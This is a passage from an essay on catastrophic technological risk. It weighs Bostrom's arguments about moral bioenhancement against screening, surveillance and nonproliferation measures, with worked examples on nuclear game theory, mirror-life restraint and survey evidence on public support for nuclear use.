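Suppose a great moral improvement doubles the tipping point from 1 per cent of income to 2. Somebody earning $30,000 a year would then forgo a saving of up to $600 instead of $300. If the harmful action saves $150, the improvement makes no difference, because fewer than half of people would have taken it anyway. If it saves $1,500, most people still take it and the catastrophe still happens. The extra altruism prevents the catastrophe only when the saving is between $300 and $600.

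The importance of this narrow band depends on how large the savings from harmful technologies usually are. If most savings fell between 1 and 2 per cent of income, doubling altruism would prevent most of the disasters. Bostrom gives no reason to expect that, and the savings could just as well be 5 or 20 per cent.

A tax addresses the same problem by reducing the saving. If an action saves people 5 per cent of their income and they give in at 1 per cent, a tax of slightly more than 4 per cent of income would bring the saving below the level at which they give in. If they had become altruistic enough to hold out until 2 per cent, a tax of slightly more than 3 per cent would be enough. So the moral improvement has some value even outside the narrow band, because it reduces the tax needed. But enough countries would have to adopt the tax, and Bostrom points out that they could easily fail to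 do so even if each government could perfectly enforce its own laws.

He also mentions an indirect benefit, citing Persson and Savulescu. If many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and support stronger government action, even if few individuals changed their own behaviour. This is close to Persson and Savulescu's argument about voters. The income example is about whether better people would resist temptation by themselves, so it is a fair objection to relying on private restraint, but a weaker one to the hope that better voters would accept a tax.

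### Accidents that nobody wanted

In the fourth kind of vulnerability, the people in charge use a technology because they mistakenly believe its benefits outweigh its harms. This can happen without bad motives or a failure to cooperate. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into a strange form of matter and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but experts have made serious mistakes about powerful technologies before. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

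Kinder scientists could have made the same error. Bostrom says that more caution by the pivotal actor, whose decision determines whether the accident happens, could help. But it would help only if less careful actors did not then rush ahead with the same technology, or if the world had found some other protection by the time they did.

Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. If they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter, the leaders of the American project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might accept that risk, and this fear might have led them to go ahead. Bostrom classes this as a problem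 of rivalry rather than a pure accident, and suggests that companies or states racing to build superintelligent machines could face the same choice.

### Small groups and two rivals

When only a handful of actors matter, cooperation may be easier. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in the 1960s. Suppose a public good is worth 100 to a group and costs 20. In a group of four equal members, each gains 25, so any one of them would come out ahead even after paying the whole cost. In a group of a hundred equal members, each gains 1, and nobody will pay 20 for that. David Hume had similarly observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows the other's mind and can see that the work will stop if he drops out, but that a thousand people could hardly do so.

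Olson added that a large group can still succeed if one member has a big enough stake. If someone in the group of a hundred stood to gain 30, that person would pay the 20 and the others would benefit without paying. Small groups usually provide less of the shared good than would be best for them, because each member stops paying when the next bit of spending costs more than his own share of the benefit, even if the group as a whole would gain from it.

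The advantage of small numbers can disappear quickly as a group grows. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether groups in an experiment would set up an institution to enforce cooperation among their members. Groups of eight or twelve almost never succeeded, unlike groups of four. In the larger groups, fewer people were willing to be bound by the rules, and those who were willing had trouble reaching a unanimous decision. Governments have diplomats and years to negotiate, so the exact numbers may not carry over to treaties, but it would be unwise to assume that nine nuclear powers can coordinate as easily as two.

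It can also be hard to tell how many people control a technology that seems to be in only a few hands. Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, that for much of the Cold War American presidents had delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

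The members of Olson's groups want the same thing and disagree only about who should contribute to it. Two rivals with nuclear weapons, A and B, may each want peace and still fear that the other will attack. The table below uses invented numbers to show what can happen when a first strike gives a large advantage. In each cell, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B strikes |
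|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| A strikes | −10, −100 | −60, −60 |

If A is sure what B will do, A does best to do the same, since waiting when B waits gives 0 rather than −10, and striking when B strikes gives −60 rather than −100. Usually A isn't sure, so let q be the probability A assigns to B striking. Waiting then gives A an average result of −100q, and striking gives −10(1 − q) − 60q, so striking is better once q exceeds one in five. B makes the same calculation, and each knows the other is making it, so modest suspicions can reinforce each other until both attack.

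Matters are worse if conquest brings economic gains. Suppose that striking a rival who waited was worth +5 instead of −10. Each side would then do better to strike, whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up at −60 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) warns that states with no authority above them cannot reach the good outcome if they play such a game only once. An arms race can have the same structure, with building a weapon in place of using it. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identifies circumstances in which rational players make a catastrophe certain even though avoiding it is in their collective interest.

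Two governments can get out of the situation in the original table without any change in their values. If both had submarines that could survive any attack and retaliate, striking would no longer limit the damage. The −60 in the table would become −100, and the −10 might become −90. Even a government certain that its rival was about to attack would then gain nothing by going first. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely credit secure forces like these with making the Cold War more stable from the mid-1960s.

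A change in motives could also work. Suppose that each government cared half as much about losses on the other side as about its own. For A, striking a rival who waited would then count as −60, being struck while waiting as −105, and a mutual attack as −90. A would now strike only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before. A moderate change in two governments would thus have a large effect, which supports Bostrom's view that preferences matter more when few actors are involved. But each government would also have to know that the other had changed, and a rival's intentions are much harder for inspectors to verify than its number of missiles. If A became more humane and B did not notice, B would be as frightened as before.

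### When a technology gets cheaper

The number of people who can cause a disaster may grow over time. A new technology often requires rare skills and specialised equipment, and an average person may not be able to use it for several years. Bostrom gives the example of a dangerous biological technique that at first only experts in certain laboratories can carry out. During this period, screening job applicants more closely could noticeably reduce the risk, although he thinks changing people's preferences would do little once anyone could use the technique. American institutions already vet staff who work with dangerous pathogens, but no worldwide system exists, so someone with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules.

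Screening would also give people time to prepare protections that do not depend on knowing who the users are. For the same reason, Bostrom wants to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. A method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would enable more governments, and perhaps eventually private groups, to build nuclear weapons. Agreements among the present nuclear powers would then cover less of the danger. Falling costs raise a similar problem for agreements among the few developers of advanced AI.

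But a technology can become cheap without becoming available to everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being free to buy a synthesis machine. Biologists would still get their DNA, and governments would supervise a few companies instead of every laboratory and hobbyist. This would work only as long as other people could not easily buy or build the machines, so governments would need to control the machines as well as the DNA.

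## When many people could cause a catastrophe, can moral change prevent it?

Supervising DNA synthesis would reduce the number of people able to build a dangerous pathogen, while moral enhancement would reduce the share of those people who want to build one. Both would lower the chance of disaster, but when a great many people have the means, even a large fall in that share lowers the chance only a little.

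### The chance that somebody does it

Suppose that N people can each cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small chance p of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one particular person does nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives the result when p is one in a million a year, and again when some moral improvement has halved it.

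| People able to cause the disaster | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

With ten people, the danger is remote and halving p halves it. With a million, halving p cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 63 to 39 per cent. That is a real gain for one year, but at 39 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is still 92 per cent. With ten million people, halving p mainly lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe from about five weeks to about ten. To get the annual chance down to 1 per cent, p would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion.

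When p is this small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, the average number of attacks to expect in a year. Cutting N a thousandfold would therefore work as well as cutting p a thousandfold. No school or drug has made a population a thousand times less likely to commit murder, but there are precedents for limiting N. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no terrorist group or other private body is believed ever to have had one.

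The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes everyone has the same p, although p is practically zero for most people and nearly all the danger comes from a few. Second, it assumes people act independently, although a war or a new ideology can push many of them towards violence at once. Attacks then bunch together in some years, and the other years are safer than the formula implies.

### Why halving the would-be destroyers does so little

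In the table, one attack is always enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom considers a situation in which nobody yet knows how destructive the next technology will be. He thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual of would-be destroyers includes more than one person in a million, a proportion equal to about 8,200 people today. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from technologies that almost anyone could use by only 5 or 10 per cent.

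Bostrom compares R, the number of would-be destroyers, with K, the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The disaster happens if K is no larger than R. For a terrible pathogen K might be 1, and for a small bomb it might be many thousands. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability for K evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that K is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 1,000 and 2,000.

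Doubling 1 thirteen times gives about 8,200, so there are 13 equally likely ranges for K in which 8,200 attackers would be enough. Halving the residual to 4,100 makes only the last of these ranges safe, or about 8 per cent of them.

In symbols, if K could be anything from 1 up to some maximum M, the chance of devastation is ln R / ln M. Dividing R by some factor f reduces that chance by the fraction ln f / ln R. M drops out, so its exact value doesn't matter as long as it is larger than R. With R at 8,200, the results are:

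| Cut in the number of would-be destroyers | Would-be destroyers left | Cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,100 | 8% |
| 90% | 820 | 26% |
| 99% | 82 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

On the same assumptions, Bostrom's range of 5 to 10 per cent corresponds to a residual of between a million and a thousand people.

These figures depend heavily on the logarithmic scale, which reflects ignorance about future weapons rather than evidence about them. If every value of K up to the maximum were equally likely, halving the residual would halve the risk. If a disaster always took at least 1,000 attackers, halving the residual would cut the risk by a third. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks that even very destructive technologies probably require some minimum number of coordinated attackers. He adds that a smaller residual would give people more time, a benefit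 left out of calculations of whether disaster ever happens.

Other assumptions make moral change look even less effective. Bostrom says that a technology that lets an average person kill a million people is about as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people. Even if each attacker killed only a million, about 1,230 attackers would reach it. If all 8,200 members of the residual would otherwise act and succeed, halving their number would not prevent devastation in any of his five cases.

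### Could goodness spread like immunity?

The calculation so far counts only the people whom a treatment changes directly. But behaviour passes from person to person, so treating some people should also affect others. Gibson thinks Persson and Savulescu overlooked this when they argued for compulsory treatment. Gibson cites research on rudeness at work by Trevor Foulk and his colleagues, who found that people who are treated rudely can pass the rudeness on to others who never met the original offender.

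Vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. In the simplest model, each case infects r other people when nobody is immune, and the disease dies out once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/r. If cruelty spread the same way and each cruel act led to two more, treating just over half the population would make it decline, because untreated people would meet fewer cruel people to copy and more kind ones. Gibson does not estimate the real threshold, and accepts that it may be impossible to find, or so high that only compulsion could reach it.

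This argument is reasonable for ordinary wrongdoing, and perhaps for the voters whom Persson and Savulescu want to make more generous, but it is much weaker for isolated attackers. Gibson concedes that herd immunity would not directly stop small groups or individuals who set out to cause ultimate harm, and leaves them to the police and counterterrorism agencies, in the hope that these agencies would have fewer suspects to watch.

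That could happen, since extremists often get their ideas from other people, and some researchers have modelled terrorist ideology as a contagion. But a reader can also pick up an idea from a manifesto whose author lives on another continent or died decades ago, and kind neighbours do not prevent that. On the assumptions in the table above, even a programme that removed nine-tenths of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only about a quarter.

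It is also unclear who would volunteer for moral enhancement. Gibson admits that governments struggle even to keep up vaccination rates. Specker and colleagues found a related worry in the literature, that a few unenhanced people might exploit the good intentions of the enhanced majority. One writer they quote expects each country to wait for its worse neighbours to go first. Another replies that virtuous people need not be meek.

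Parker Crutchfield, a bioethicist at Western Michigan University, agrees with Persson and Savulescu's original view that moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, but thinks it should also be secret, according to BioEdge's *Protecting the world through moral bioenhancement*. He argues that an open programme would meet resistance and the government would have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused, whereas a secret one would treat everyone alike. Secrecy would prevent people from refusing, but it would not help with those whose bodies fail to respond to the treatment. It would also require a great many officials and technicians, in every country, to keep quiet.

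### Attackers with strong moral motives

The argument so far assumes that stronger moral motives make a person less dangerous. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. Some people would press it because of a private grievance. The two teenagers who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 were apparently taking revenge for bullying, and Torres thinks they would have pressed it. Stronger sympathy for others might have stopped them.

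It is less clear what effect more altruism would have had on James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010. He wanted the channel to broadcast programmes that would help reverse human civilisation, and he regarded children as future pollution. Lee already cared intensely about something larger than himself, as do members of apocalyptic sects such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Torres writes that such people can feel a "grandiose sense of moral urgency", which they use to justify almost any cruelty.

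In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres argues that moral enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people while making others considerably more dangerous. Lee and Aum Shinrikyo, discussed earlier, may be examples of the second group. Valerie Hardcastle makes a similar point in *Lone Wolf Terrorists and the Impotence of Moral Enhancement* (2018), writing that lone attackers often feel strong empathy for the suffering of a community they have adopted and want to right what they see as a grave injustice. Persson and Savulescu propose to strengthen both empathy and the sense of justice. One of Hardcastle's examples is Christopher Cornell, a young man who plotted to attack the United States Capitol and later said he was so dedicated that he had "risked [his] whole life".

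To illustrate how the two effects could combine, suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 would-be destroyers are motivated by a grudge and 40 by a cause. If a treatment halves the first group but enlarges the second by a quarter, 30 with a grudge and 50 with a cause remain, a fifth fewer in total. On the assumptions used above, that reduction would lower the risk by between 2 and 3 per cent.

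Persson and Savulescu could answer that they want people to care about everyone, and that nobody who did would release a plague. That is a fair reply to the example of a man who cares only about his own side. But a treatment may make people favour their own group, as oxytocin does. Hardcastle also objects that stronger motives aren't enough to make people more moral, because they would first have to agree on what is good and how to achieve it. A radical environmentalist who counts every animal's life equally has wide sympathies but might still conclude that the planet would be better off without humans.

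Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. A compulsory program would also treat the people it made worse, so it would help only if the gains among everyone else outweighed that harm.

Torres's survey of attackers gives one reason for optimism. States and political terrorists nearly always want to survive, and Torres knows of no major group that has wanted to kill everyone including itself. The number of people who would kill everyone if they could may therefore be far below one in a million. If there were 82 such people rather than 8,200, halving the number would cut the risk by 16 per cent, twice as much as before. But Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe is well short of extinction, and he counts people who might destroy a city out of curiosity, for ransom or because of delusions.

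### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Some disasters would need no malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If they all follow their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, and the first to act will tend to be whoever most overestimates the benefits.

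The formula for attackers also applies to mistakes. Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to try, and each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40 per cent, and with fifty it is 92 per cent. More altruism would not lower these figures unless it also improved people's judgement.

An entry on the EA Forum gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. Leaks of weapons secrets are another. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. The writer, Howard Morland, believed that official secrecy helped sustain the production of such weapons. His reason was public-spirited, and a more altruistic writer might well have been even more determined to publish.

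As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. For instance, someone considering a risky action might put the decision to the group or defer to the majority. Willingness to defer is arguably a moral trait, so education could encourage it, but it is closer to modesty than to altruism.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is one criticism of the proposal. Deference can prevent useful research. If fifty laboratories all had to approve a useful experiment, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they would block it 92 per cent of the time. The case for deferring is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, since a laboratory can usually run a delayed experiment later.

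Accidents also add to the danger as a technology spreads. Torres notes that a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. If professionals in a regulated laboratory can make that mistake, millions of hobbyists with similar equipment would surely do worse, even if they meant no harm.

### Watching everybody

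If p cannot fall far enough and N is already large, the remaining option is preventive policing. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

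The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it caught all 8,200 would-be destroyers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would still flag 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for each would-be destroyer. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each would-be destroyer. This system would lock up ten times that many unless officers could quickly clear most suspects.

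A monitoring system would also have to cover the whole world. If one attack could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers would require strong global governance as well. The system would also have to exist before a dangerous discovery is published, because within days a blogger might explain how to misuse it.

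Bostrom argues that the possibility of such technologies is one reason to build all this, but he also lists reasons against it and does not recommend it. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. Even if one government kept the system switched off, the next could misuse it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can see the recordings, but leaves open how well that would work in practice.

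Ćirković objects more directly that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, oppression radicalises more people, and the state responds with more surveillance. He would rather resist totalitarian movements and deradicalise their followers and victims, so that fewer people would cause a catastrophe.

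A novel is thin evidence for how often this happens. Still, the proposal has an advantage over moral bioenhancement, because it addresses the experiences that turn particular people into destroyers and leaves everyone else alone. But by the same arithmetic, deradicalising half of these people would reduce the risk by about 8 per cent. Heavy surveillance that doubled their number would raise it by the same amount, though an effective system would also stop many of them from succeeding.

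### Checking orders and customers

Less drastic controls try to keep N small. Bostrom suggests vetting laboratory staff, licensing amateur biologists, tracking key materials and equipment better, and setting stricter rules requiring biotechnology suppliers to know who their customers are. He warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not last. They would be useless against anything like his "easy nukes", whose ingredients people could find anywhere.

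Biology offers more opportunities for control, because someone who wants to build a pathogen may have to order DNA. A synthesis company can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. This puts most of the burden on a limited number of firms, while most scientists only have to do some paperwork. Screening doesn't depend on the customer's motives, so it can also stop a well-meaning researcher who has misjudged a risk.

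Screening has a weakest-link problem, but the weak links are suppliers, not everyone who might do harm. A determined buyer whom one company turns away can try others until one fails to check, so screening by companies with 90 per cent of the market would stop fewer than 90 per cent of attackers. Governments would need rules that bind every supplier, including those abroad. Screening against a list of known dangers also offers less protection against new ones. But getting a limited number of companies to follow a rule, even across borders, is a far smaller task than changing the motives of everyone who might buy from them.

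AI models could weaken these controls by giving beginners knowledge that only specialists used to have. A model can supply explanations and help correct mistakes, but a beginner also needs practice with living material and someone willing to sell the supplies. Many more people could soon be capable of doing harm if a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but controls on what people can buy will keep much of their value if practice or supplies matter more.

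### Stopping mirror life early

Campaigners against mirror life are trying to act while the number of people who could create it is still close to zero. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. Natural predators might be unable to eat them, and immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants.

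In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria. *biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from the same month, says they recommended that nobody create such bacteria, even as an experiment and however tight the security, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of those who signed had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. They believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. Science Focus also reports no known active projects, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded some, a few as recently as 2019. Experts estimate that solving the technical problems would take another 10 to 30 years.

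Like most scientists who had thought about the question, these researchers had assumed that mirror organisms would hardly interact with ordinary life and would therefore be harmless. Many of them changed their minds after discussing it in detail with colleagues. This was close to a case of the unilateralist's curse, and better information, shared among a small group of specialists, resolved it. The specialists did not need better motives because they already cared about the consequences.

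The mirror-life scientists also had the advantage of time. They could explain the danger openly because nobody was close to being able to act on it. Bostrom describes a scientist without that advantage, who discovers an easy way to make a bomb. He will persuade few colleagues to stop unless he explains why he is alarmed, but explaining it spreads the dangerous knowledge.

The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quoted supporters of the halt but also reported the view of one immunologist, Dr Perrin, that the warning had paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs that could help. If Perrin is right, the danger is smaller than the campaigners think, but waiting also sacrifices fairly little while mirror bacteria are decades away.

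More would be lost if the halt spread to neighbouring research. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the campaigners set up to discuss the risks, warned that other kinds of bioscience might soon make mirror life possible inadvertently. Some of that work could be valuable. At the fund's request, the National Academies held a workshop that considered mirror molecules as possible medicines as well as the risks of mirror bacteria. So scientists will have to agree on which steps short of a living organism are too dangerous to take, which is much harder than agreeing not to make the organism.

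Most proposals for maintaining the present restraint on mirror biology are addressed to small groups. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that research funders restrict money for high-risk mirror biology and require a risk assessment with every proposal. It also suggests using international bodies to turn the restraint into a formal norm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

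Voluntary commitments suit a field with few capable laboratories, nearly all of which depend on outside money. They would do little against a government working in secret, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. They would do even less if the work became cheap enough for amateurs. If each of ten laboratories had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the agreement would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving that year. With a thousand laboratories, its chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

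## Did restraint with nuclear weapons come from leaders or from the public?

A few governments have held nuclear weapons since 1945, long enough to compare what leaders did with what ordinary people wanted. Most governments have never built them. Those that have them have not used them in war since Nagasaki, and Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals by agreement for most of the years from 1972 to 2026. Leaders and the public may deserve different amounts of credit for each of these three forms of restraint.

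### Keeping the number at nine

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

Part of the explanation is that plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. But dozens of countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada, have had the necessary industry for decades. The choice they face is roughly this. A government will build the bomb if:

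S > C + dL

S is the security and prestige the government expects from having the bomb, C is the cost of making it, d is the chance that others discover the project in time, and L is what the government would lose if they did, such as trade, aid or an ally. The numbers in the table are invented, and L is 60 throughout.

| | S | C + dL | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (C = 20, d = 0.2) | 50 | 32 | Yes |
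| Inspections raise d to 0.6 | 50 | 56 | No |
| Export controls raise C to 40 | 50 | 52 | No |
| An alliance lowers S to 30 | 30 | 32 | No |

Any one of the three measures is enough here, and none of them makes the government less selfish.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also affects S by reassuring governments that their neighbours are not building bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. They were still adversaries, each with thousands of warheads ready to use against the other, but both preferred to have fewer nuclear powers in the world.

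Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build weapons. Their record is mixed. Before 1991, they visited the sites Iraq had declared while Saddam Hussein's scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere. Governments afterwards agreed on stronger rules that let inspectors look beyond declared sites.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on what they would not sell without safeguards. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan later got round these rules by selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so a single determined supplier could undo some of the others' work.

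An alliance can make a country less likely to build a bomb, because a protected country has less need of one and risks losing its protector if it builds one. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops. The United States cast doubt on the future of the alliance and on financing for South Korean reactors, and it pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. North Korea had much to fear and far less trade or friendly relations to lose, and none of these measures stopped it.

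When other ways of stopping a nuclear weapons program fail, governments have sometimes used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An attack makes a bomb harder to build, but it may also convince the government under attack that it needs one.

It is hard to know how many countries would have nuclear weapons without these efforts to prevent their spread. Forecasts in the 1960s were based largely on which countries could build the weapons, and some of those countries may never have wanted to. Sweden explored building a bomb, but its leaders gave up the idea partly because of opposition within the governing Social Democratic party, whose women's federation campaigned against it. Still, South Korea's restraint is hard to explain without American pressure, and far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy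 forecast.

### What Americans say they would accept

The nine nuclear-armed states could still use their weapons, and many scholars long thought a moral taboo helped to prevent this. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested how strong this taboo was among the American public. A representative sample read a news story in which al-Qaeda was developing a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and chose whether to destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. People seemed to care mostly about which strike would work. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both had the same chance of success, but about half did when the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance and the conventional one 45 per cent.

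In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then posed a much harsher choice. They wanted to recreate the situation of 1945 in an imaginary war between the United States and Iran (Stanford News, 2017). Continuing the ground war would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city might end the war but would kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told an audience that about 60 per cent of the public would approve of the strike, and almost as many would approve if it killed two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Support was lower, at around half, when people had to say which course they would choose themselves.

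The newest version of the experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story did not mention American deaths, about 14 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When 40,000 American deaths were expected, 50 per cent did. Support for killing two million Iranians rose from about 15 to 36 per cent. More than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers.

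About 70 per cent of the choices in the new study were for continuing the ground war, so support for using nuclear weapons was clearly lower than in 2017. This may not mean that Americans have changed their minds. The respondents came from a paid online panel that was highly educated and evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. They also said which option they preferred, whereas the 60 per cent in 2017 approved of a decision somebody else had made.

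Many of the people who favoured a strike had a moral reason, which was to protect their country's soldiers. Women were more likely than men to support a strike when the story included a number of American deaths, and less likely when it did not. A taste for punishment mattered too. People who endorsed at least five of eight harsh attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to favour a strike as those who endorsed one or none. The effect of moral enhancement would therefore depend heavily on whether stronger altruism extended to Iranians and whether a stronger sense of justice included a wish for retribution.

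Americans are not unusual in supporting nuclear use. Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 per cent of participants supported it even when a foreign country carried it out, though none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons.

American presidents have waged wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, although a president can order their use without anyone else's approval. If a third to a half of voters would accept a strike in bad enough circumstances, this restraint cannot have depended on nearly everyone finding nuclear use unthinkable. This seriously weakens the claim that the whole population must improve morally before such weapons are tolerably safe.

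The public may still have contributed to restraint. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist best known for the idea of a nuclear taboo, argues from historical records that American leaders after 1945 felt constrained by public revulsion at the bomb, for example during the Korean War. Survey participants who spend a few minutes reading an invented news story have not seen photographs of burned children, but a president would expect voters to see them the day after a nuclear strike. Public opinion also changes in response to arguments. In later work by Sagan and Valentino, the subject of CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, people read arguments for and against nuclear use together, and an argument's effect depended partly on whether it told them something they had not already considered.

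### Officials and legislators

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, compared the American public with military officers and strategists. The professionals were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as were members of the public who knew more about the weapons or gave the subject more attention. If knowledge causes this reluctance, the finding supports the kind of campaign Einstein wanted in 1946. But the finding is a correlation, and people who read about nuclear weapons may differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

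*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) also examines how officials reasoned, using declassified files from war games in which senior American officials acted out crises. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) counts 26 games in the study, played between 1958 and 1972. Players said they held back because of the danger of retaliation or escalation in twelve games, the weapons' lack of practical use in nine, the damage to their country's reputation in eight, and ethical concerns in only three. In one game, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how bombing would deter further attacks.

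Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Ludvik takes this as a warning against using surveys of the public to explain what leaders do.

He also finds weaknesses in the study. The players knew that no one would die, about a quarter of the decisions on how to classify their reasons are debatable, and many scenarios are described in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons.

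The eight games in which players worried about reputation are the hardest to interpret. A country's reputation suffers only if other people disapprove, so these officials were responding to other people's moral judgement even if they did not share it. They would have had one less reason to hold back if the rest of the world had regarded the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon. Officials may also prefer to give practical reasons in front of colleagues. So the files are fair evidence that leaders can show restraint without being especially moral, but weaker evidence that public morality made no difference.

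Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, but the United States keeps about 20 nuclear bombs at an air base there, and German pilots would drop them in a war. In *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, Onderco and Smetana (2021) put the same questions to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and to 2,020 citizens. Among the politicians, 57 per cent thought the bombs deterred nuclear attacks on NATO countries, compared with 34 per cent of the public. Both groups strongly opposed using the bombs, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike.

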